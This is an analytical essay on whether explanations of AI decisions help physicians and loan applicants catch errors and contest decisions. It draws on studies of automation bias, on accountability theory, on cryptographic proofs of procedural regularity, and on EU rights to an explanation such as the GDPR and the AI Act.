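A language model can cite sources for its answers, which should make them easier to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians and CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians answered each question, saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy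 rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so the physicians weren't following CORA blindly. These are averages, though, and the results differed greatly between answers whose citations looked convincing and answers whose citations didn't.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
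|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues think that a passage about the right disease can make an answer look well founded even if the passage doesn't show that the answer is correct. This is plausible, but the study can't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by a wrong answer may have been more inclined to find support for it. Only 48 decisions tested resistance to wrong advice, and no group saw answers without citations. Randomly attaching good, irrelevant or no citations to the same answers would test the effect more directly, and the researchers propose a similar experiment.

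Training doctors to be sceptical doesn't seem to be enough. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2026. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians trained in AI still showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors using second-opinion systems more often made the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. A hospital that encourages distrust to reduce automation bias could lead doctors to ignore good advice even more often.

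### Why the results conflict

Some studies report that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes one in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Raees and Papangelis found mixed results for the methods researchers have tried for improving reliance on AI, including explanations. Differences between the experiments account for much of the variation in results.

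When an experiment tests only correct advice, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will raise their accuracy, so higher accuracy doesn't show that they are judging the advice better. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge.

Average accuracy can be a misleading measure of whether explanations help people judge advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the use of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. On these figures, explanations would raise average accuracy for any model that is right more than about a third of the time, even though they didn't make people better at recognising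 its mistakes. Explanations that show similar past cases may involve a sharper trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), they increased the use of correct advice compared with lists of important features, but people who saw them were less likely to stick to their own correct answers.

The kind of error matters at least as much. More than nine in ten of the FCA's participants spotted the incorrect debt collection entry, because they could compare the explanation with the applicant's profile. An explanation can expose an error only if it contains something the reader can check against other knowledge. Doctors could question the pneumonia model's rule about asthma because they knew asthma was dangerous. But if an X-ray model overestimated the risk of pneumonia in elderly patients, a map highlighting part of the lung would not show the role of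 age, even if the map were accurate.

Checking also has to be worth the effort. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make it easier to verify an answer than to accept it blindly. A short quotation from a patient's notes might do this, but a chart of 46 feature attributions probably wouldn't. Someone in a hurry may not look at the chart at all. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that people find very reassuring.

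Expertise helps people resist bad advice, but even experts can be misled. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin disease by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations were associated with more automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was fictional, and its first ten suggestions were always correct to win the readers' trust, so accuracy may fall less in a hospital.

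The difficulty of the task can also change the result. In the randomised study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI assistant seemed to help mainly in harder cases and among doctors who were less accurate without it. Those doctors have the most to gain from good advice, but they are presumably also the least able to notice when the advice is wrong.

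Few experiments check whether people read the explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a simple way to check. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations of an AI's recommended insulin doses without telling the doctors, so that the contribution listed for one fact actually belonged to another. Doctors who follow the advice just as readily when the explanation is shuffled are responding to the presence of an explanation, not its content. Every trial of explanations would benefit from including shuffled ones.

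### What a hospital panel wanted

Bjelogrlic and colleagues instead asked people what they needed. They held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a panel of health professionals, software developers, administrators, patients, carers and medical students. In one workshop, participants sorted possible transparency measures into essential, useful and accessory. The ability to request human review of an automated decision ranked highest, with 84% calling it essential and nobody calling it accessory. Explaining the factors behind a decision, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence were each essential to 68% of participants.

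The panel was small and self-selected. The hospital enrolled 31 of 44 volunteers, 29 answered the opening survey, and 20 to 29 attended each workshop. All the published percentages from the sorting exercise are multiples of four, which suggests that 25 people took part and that the 84% was 21 of them. Of the 29 who answered the survey, 13 had never heard of AI transparency. Bjelogrlic and colleagues present the numbers as a demonstration of their method, not as an estimate of what hospital staff think.

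The panel wanted more transparency where AI would intervene more deeply in care. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average minimum transparency rating rose from 6.5 for a public chatbot to 7.7 for a tool that recommends treatment. A 20-minute briefing on explanation methods and their limits made no detectable difference to these ratings, though a longer course might have.

These are preferences, and the FCA's experiment shows that people can prefer information that makes their judgement worse. Human reviewers can also defer to the machine, so a hospital that offers human review should have the second doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. This takes longer than approving the AI's answer, but recording a judgement first removed the disadvantage of visible weights in the apartment experiment.

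## Does transparency make decision makers answerable?

Even a clear and accurate explanation can't overturn a decision by itself. A lender could tell an applicant exactly why it refused her, then ignore her reply and leave a wrong entry in her file. Someone has to be able to change the decision, as a second doctor can overturn a machine's diagnosis.

### What accountability requires

Bovens wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to help establish whether EU officials and agencies answer to anybody. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These range from fines to bad publicity, and somebody other than the forum may impose them. Ombudsmen, for example, usually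 can't enforce their recommendations, but a parliament can put pressure on the minister responsible.

Suppose the invented lender voluntarily publishes its whole formula and sends every refused applicant a faithful explanation. It would still lack much of what Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

| Part of accountability | Does the lender's openness supply it? |
|---|---|
| A forum | No. Anyone can read the website, but nobody has the job of examining it |
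| A duty to come forward | No. The lender chose to publish and can stop |
| Explanation | Yes |
| Justification | No. The formula gives no reason why the threshold should be 45 |
| Questions and judgment | No, although the information would help anyone who had to judge |
| Possible consequences | No |

Bovens calls open government a very important prerequisite for accountability, but not a form of it. *Transparent to whom* makes the same argument about algorithms, concluding that they cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. New York's hiring law had almost no such audience, because the agency in charge mostly waited for complaints.

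Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* lists ten limits of transparency. The most important one here is that exposure has no effect on an organisation that can ignore it without consequences. If bad practices continue after everyone has seen them, the public may become more cynical. An organisation can disclose so much that nobody finds the important part, for instance by printing its records on hundreds of reams of paper. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information themselves.

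Ananny and Crawford go further and argue that looking inside a system is the wrong way to understand it, because its power comes from connections between code, people and institutions. This is partly true of Rotterdam, where much of the harm came from what investigators did after the model flagged someone. But the journalists needed the model itself to measure its bias.

### Proving that the lender followed its rule

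In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Publishing a rule doesn't prove that an official used it in a particular case. It can also do damage. If a tax authority announced which signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would avoid them. Kroll and colleagues instead wanted organisations to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they had applied the same rule to everybody and had set it before they knew whom it would affect.

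The invented lender could prove it in four steps:

1. Before it takes any applications, the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment to its formula and threshold. This is a short string of data that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the formula from it, and the lender can't secretly swap the formula for another one.
2. For each application, the lender publishes similar commitments to the applicant's data and to the decision.
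3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the sealed formula, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed decision. The checker learns nothing else about the contents.
4. If the applicant sues, a court can order the lender to open the envelopes. If the lender can't or won't, the court can assume the worst about what was in them.

The same tools can prove more specific claims, such as that changing an applicant's gender would not have changed her score. This makes trade secrecy a weaker excuse. Dun & Bradstreet might have been able to prove to the Austrian customer its claim of "equal weighting" without revealing the formula, and if it had failed to prove the claim, that would have been informative too.

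The fourth step needs a court, though, so the method produces good evidence for a forum without creating one. Kroll and colleagues also accept that a consistently applied rule can still be bad policy. The proof covers only the data as the lender recorded them, so if the applicant's file contained a late payment that she never made, the proof would still correctly confirm that the lender's formula turns that file into a score of 75 and a refusal.

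### Three meanings of a correct decision

Suppose the late payment belonged to someone with the same name. The applicant then has only two marks, high card use and a short history. Her true score is 10 + 25 = 35, so under the lender's rule she should get the loan.

Every explanation of her score of 75 could still be faithful. The entry for a late payment raised the score, and Shapley values correctly assign it 20 of the 65 points. The counterfactual is also accurate, because the model would have given her 35 without that entry. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model, and here the model worked as designed.

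Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate three decisions that are easy to confuse in such a case:

- The **normatively correct** decision fits the fact that the decision maker cares about. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it should approve anyone who will.
- The **epistemically correct** decision is the right one given accurate data on the chosen inputs. The bank approves if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability that someone with characteristics x will repay and τ is the bank's threshold.
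- The **actual** decision depends on what the bank has. It approves if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is its model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file.

"Normative" here means only that the decision fits the decision maker's own aims, which may be bad. A bank can't make the normatively correct decision every time, because some people who look certain to repay will lose their jobs. It accepts a level of risk of such mistakes when it chooses a threshold.

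A person can contest a decision on normative grounds if it misjudges the fact at issue, and on epistemic grounds if it misjudges what her accurate data warrant. If the lender's formula is sound, the applicant has epistemic grounds, because her accurate data warrant a loan. Nobody can yet say whether she also has normative grounds, because nobody knows whether she would repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model makes an epistemically wrong decision about some similar case. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate for some similar case is inaccurate, even if its decisions about all similar cases are right. Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so neither finding gives a bank much reason to reverse a particular refusal.

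### Errors next door

Common explanation methods reach only those two weaker levels, according to Freiesleben and colleagues. They tested the idea that people can find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. In one example, an overfitted decision tree trained on German credit data refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344. The counterfactual explanation was that the model would have approved a request for 1,382. The LIME explanation likewise showed that asking for more raised the applicant's chances.

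This looks like a mistake, but the explanation doesn't show where the mistake is. The bank may have been wrong to refuse the smaller loan, or it may be wrong to approve the larger one. In the second case, the applicant has found an error but still has no claim to the money.

Their proofs use an invented model in which there is always a mistaken decision on a similar case. The true probability of repayment is x, which runs from 0 to 1, and the bank should approve anyone at or above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else, so it is too high for most people and falls as x rises above 0.5. The table uses their three cases, except that the first neighbour is moved slightly to put it clearly above the model's threshold.

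| True probability | Model's estimate | Actual decision | What the explanation reveals | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse, correctly | Counterfactual: someone at 0.26 would get the loan | The approval at 0.26 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | approve, correctly | LIME: the estimate falls as applicants get better | The estimates, but none of the decisions within 0.1 |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | approve, correctly | Anchor: the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 | Approvals below 0.5 |

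The third method, Anchors, finds conditions under which the model makes the same decision in nearly all similar cases. It can expose a bad rule, such as approving everyone in a range that includes poor risks. But a person in that range may deserve approval for other reasons, as this applicant does.

These cases show that an odd explanation doesn't prove a decision wrong. They don't show how often odd explanations accompany wrong decisions, which a bank would need to know before dismissing a complaint. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and they think contestability needs only the latter. By that standard, if asking for more money improves an applicant's chances under a model, a refused applicant has good reason to demand a review.

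### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead decision makers to change a decision by their own standards.

The simplest ground for contesting a decision is wrong data. If a refused loan applicant can prove that she never paid late, and the model approves her once the lender corrects her record, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. To show this, she needs to see her file and to have what-if access, which is Freiesleben and colleagues' term for being able to run the model on corrected data. She needs to run the model because some errors, such as a wrong entry for the length of her short credit history, wouldn't have changed the decision.

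People can also contest a decision with evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can show her professor drafts and notes, and a reasonable professor will take them into account. A loan applicant who did pay late might likewise prove that her bank's computers had failed that week. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, extra information can never increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. But the lender has no model that includes bank failures, so the applicant has to argue that her evidence makes a difference, and someone at the lender has to be willing to listen.

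Predictive multiplicity, the third kind, occurs when equally good models make different predictions for the same person. Training can easily produce many such models, as Lin and Wang's 100 credit card models showed. If their predictions differ for an applicant who was refused, the refusal depended partly on luck.

Freiesleben and colleagues turn the disagreement into a number:

θ = the smaller of the share of models that approve her and the share that refuse her

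Suppose 70 of 100 models refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. Only one of these decisions is correct. If refusal is correct, 30% of the models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70% are. So a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The lender has to choose the 100 models at random and without looking at her case. Otherwise, it could pick 100 that all agree with its decision.

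This is a good reason to have a person review the case, but it seems a weaker reason to reverse the decision than the other two. The guaranteed chance of error can never exceed 50%, and in this example most of the equally good models also refuse her. The applicant's case would be much stronger if the lender's model had refused her while 70 of the others approved her. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a decision is right. If all 100 used the file with the false late payment, all 100 might refuse her, and θ would be 0. This is why the theorem assumes accurate data.

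All three kinds hold decision makers to their own principles. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes never reach a court, and because a bank that wants reliable borrowers should welcome finding one it has missed. They accept that it leaves out ethical objections. If a characteristic such as ethnicity predicts default in the data because of past discrimination, a decision that uses it can be epistemically correct but ethically unacceptable. They also admit that in many real disputes the two sides want different things.

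### The lender picks the explanation

Huang and Grote start from that conflict of interest. A lender may not want an applicant to find its mistakes, and it usually has several true explanations to choose from. The applicant with the false late payment would have got the loan if she had either no late payment on file or lower card use. If the lender told her only about card use, it would give her a faithful counterfactual and decent advice, but she would pay down her card and might never hear of the late payment. Huang and Grote call this kind of selection "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

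Software that reports only the smallest change that would have reversed a decision can leave out grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, which the software reports as the smallest change. He would also have got it if he had been white. Knowing about the extra year helps him with his next application, but the effect of his ethnicity is grounds for complaint about this one, and he should be able to use it whether or not it is the smallest change. A fact that supports a complaint is rarely useful as advice, because people can't change their ethnicity as they can their experience.

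The number of suspicious changes to check grows quickly with the number of characteristics. A model might not favour applicants just for being white or just for being men, but still favour white men, so someone looking for discrimination also has to test combinations. Three characteristics with one alternative each give seven changes to test, and ten give 1,023.

Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. The bank could much more easily show Aisha her record and ask whether it is right. Participants in the FCA's experiment were good at spotting this kind of error.

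Some people can't use an explanation without expert help. In another example, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue because it has learned that vegans often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. He would have to know all of this to use the counterfactual "if you were not vegan".

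Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and earlier disputes. The limit is needed because someone who asks enough questions can work out the model or other people's data. Eight questions would be enough to copy the invented lender's entire table. Case workers cost money, and well-informed applicants might learn to game the system. But a person who chooses the questions is much harder to mislead with a selective answer.

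### European rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR already lets people contest a fully automated decision that a company makes because a contract requires it or because they have consented. The company must also let them obtain human intervention and express their point of view. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

These rights are useless if no company admits to having made the decision. In the case behind the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

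The German court handling the dispute saw that this could leave her with nobody to ask. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The Court of Justice (CJEU) prevented this by treating the scoring itself as a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the ruling as the court's first interpretation of Article 22. In Bovens's terms, the ruling identified the actor. The case then went back to the German court, which still had to decide whether national law permits the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

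The Court's 2025 judgment on Dun & Bradstreet Austria then connected the two rights by holding that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues build on this to argue that an explanation could include what-if access and a report on predictive multiplicity, and that the right to express a point of view covers new evidence. Their reading is reasonable, but neither judgment requires a lender to go that far.

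A lender could also avoid Article 22 by having an employee take a genuine part in each decision. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, is harder to avoid because it covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If a lender rejects their application, it must tell them about the automated processing and how to contest the result. The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, but not mortgages, so it wouldn't help Aisha.

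The right to a review is probably more useful to the invented lender's applicant than the explanation, because a reviewer can remove the false entry and recalculate her score. But the reviewer works for the lender, and will confirm the mistake if they only check that the formula gives 75 for the data on file.

The AI Act adds two provisions, for different people. One of them, Article 13, requires the makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and act on it appropriately, which helps banks and hospitals rather than applicants and patients. In *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022) separated the duties owed to healthcare providers from those owed to patients, which come mostly from the rules on informed consent. They also criticised the Commission's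 2021 proposal for using "transparency" to mean different things for different kinds of system.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people who believe that a decision based on an AI system's output has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They have no right under the article to have the decision changed. It covers areas such as credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, but not most medical devices.

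For credit and hiring systems, both articles were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 relies on the same definition of high risk, so it may be hard to use before these dates.

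### Teachers, face recognition and nursing care

Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical model of their effect on pupils' test scores and could dismiss those with poor ratings. SAS, the company behind the model, treated its formula and code as trade secrets. In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' union to pursue its claim that this secrecy violated due process, because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district had also said that correcting one teacher's data would mean repeating the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's ratings. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

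Unlike most people, the teachers worked for a public body, and US constitutional law protected their interest in keeping their jobs. A refused borrower has no comparable claim against a private lender. The settlement removed the main consequence of scores that nobody outside could check, but it gave the teachers no explanation of their scores.

Publicity can push companies to improve their products without a court's involvement. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested face analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ and named the companies in their results. The products misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon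 and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

The auditors used photographs with known answers and published the results, without needing an explanation or access to a model. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is only suggestive, because nobody had measured their earlier performance on the same test, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also had an unusually easy way to respond, since better accuracy made their products more valuable. A lender that has to approve more applicants from a disadvantaged group may expect to lose money, so bad publicity might influence it much less.

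In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients and their families allege that the insurer used an algorithm called nH Predict to end payments for nursing care against doctors' advice. According to the complaint, more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, because the insurer had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

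A court can decide that case without an explanation of how nH Predict weighs a patient's age or diagnosis, because the main question is whether people made the decisions, as the policy promised. If the complaint's figures are right, they also show the risk of relying on a right to contest, since hardly anybody appealed even though appeals nearly always succeeded.

### Holding organisations to their results

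Some critics conclude from this kind of evidence that explanations for individuals are the wrong goal. Huang and Grote describe two alternatives. Taylor would assess how models affect society, and Grote, in earlier work with Paulo, favoured having independent institutions establish that models are safe, as they do for medicines. Patients don't need to understand how a drug works if someone competent has tested it.

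Outcome audits can find problems that no single explanation could reveal. Kroll and colleagues point out that discrimination shows up only when someone compares many people's results, and that a person who reviews her own case has no reason to report a mistake in her favour. Liability also gives organisations a reason to look for their own errors. If lenders had to compensate everyone they refused because of a wrong entry, they would probably check entries before using them, and applicants would need to know much less about credit models.

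But audits of outcomes can miss mistakes about individuals. If the invented lender refuses 10,000 people a year and 50 of them have someone else's late payment on file, its approval rates by gender and ethnicity could still look fair. The lender also can't tell when it has refused someone who would have repaid, since it never sees how those loans would have turned out. Kroll and colleagues add that testing software from the outside is the weakest way to examine it and often can't identify the cause of a problem.

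Huang and Grote themselves object that these alternatives leave the individual with nothing to do. This is also a practical problem, because a liability rule for wrong entries works only if somebody notices them, and the applicant is the person most likely to know that she never paid late. She can dispute the entry without Shapley values, but she needs to see it and to have someone at the lender who is required to answer her.
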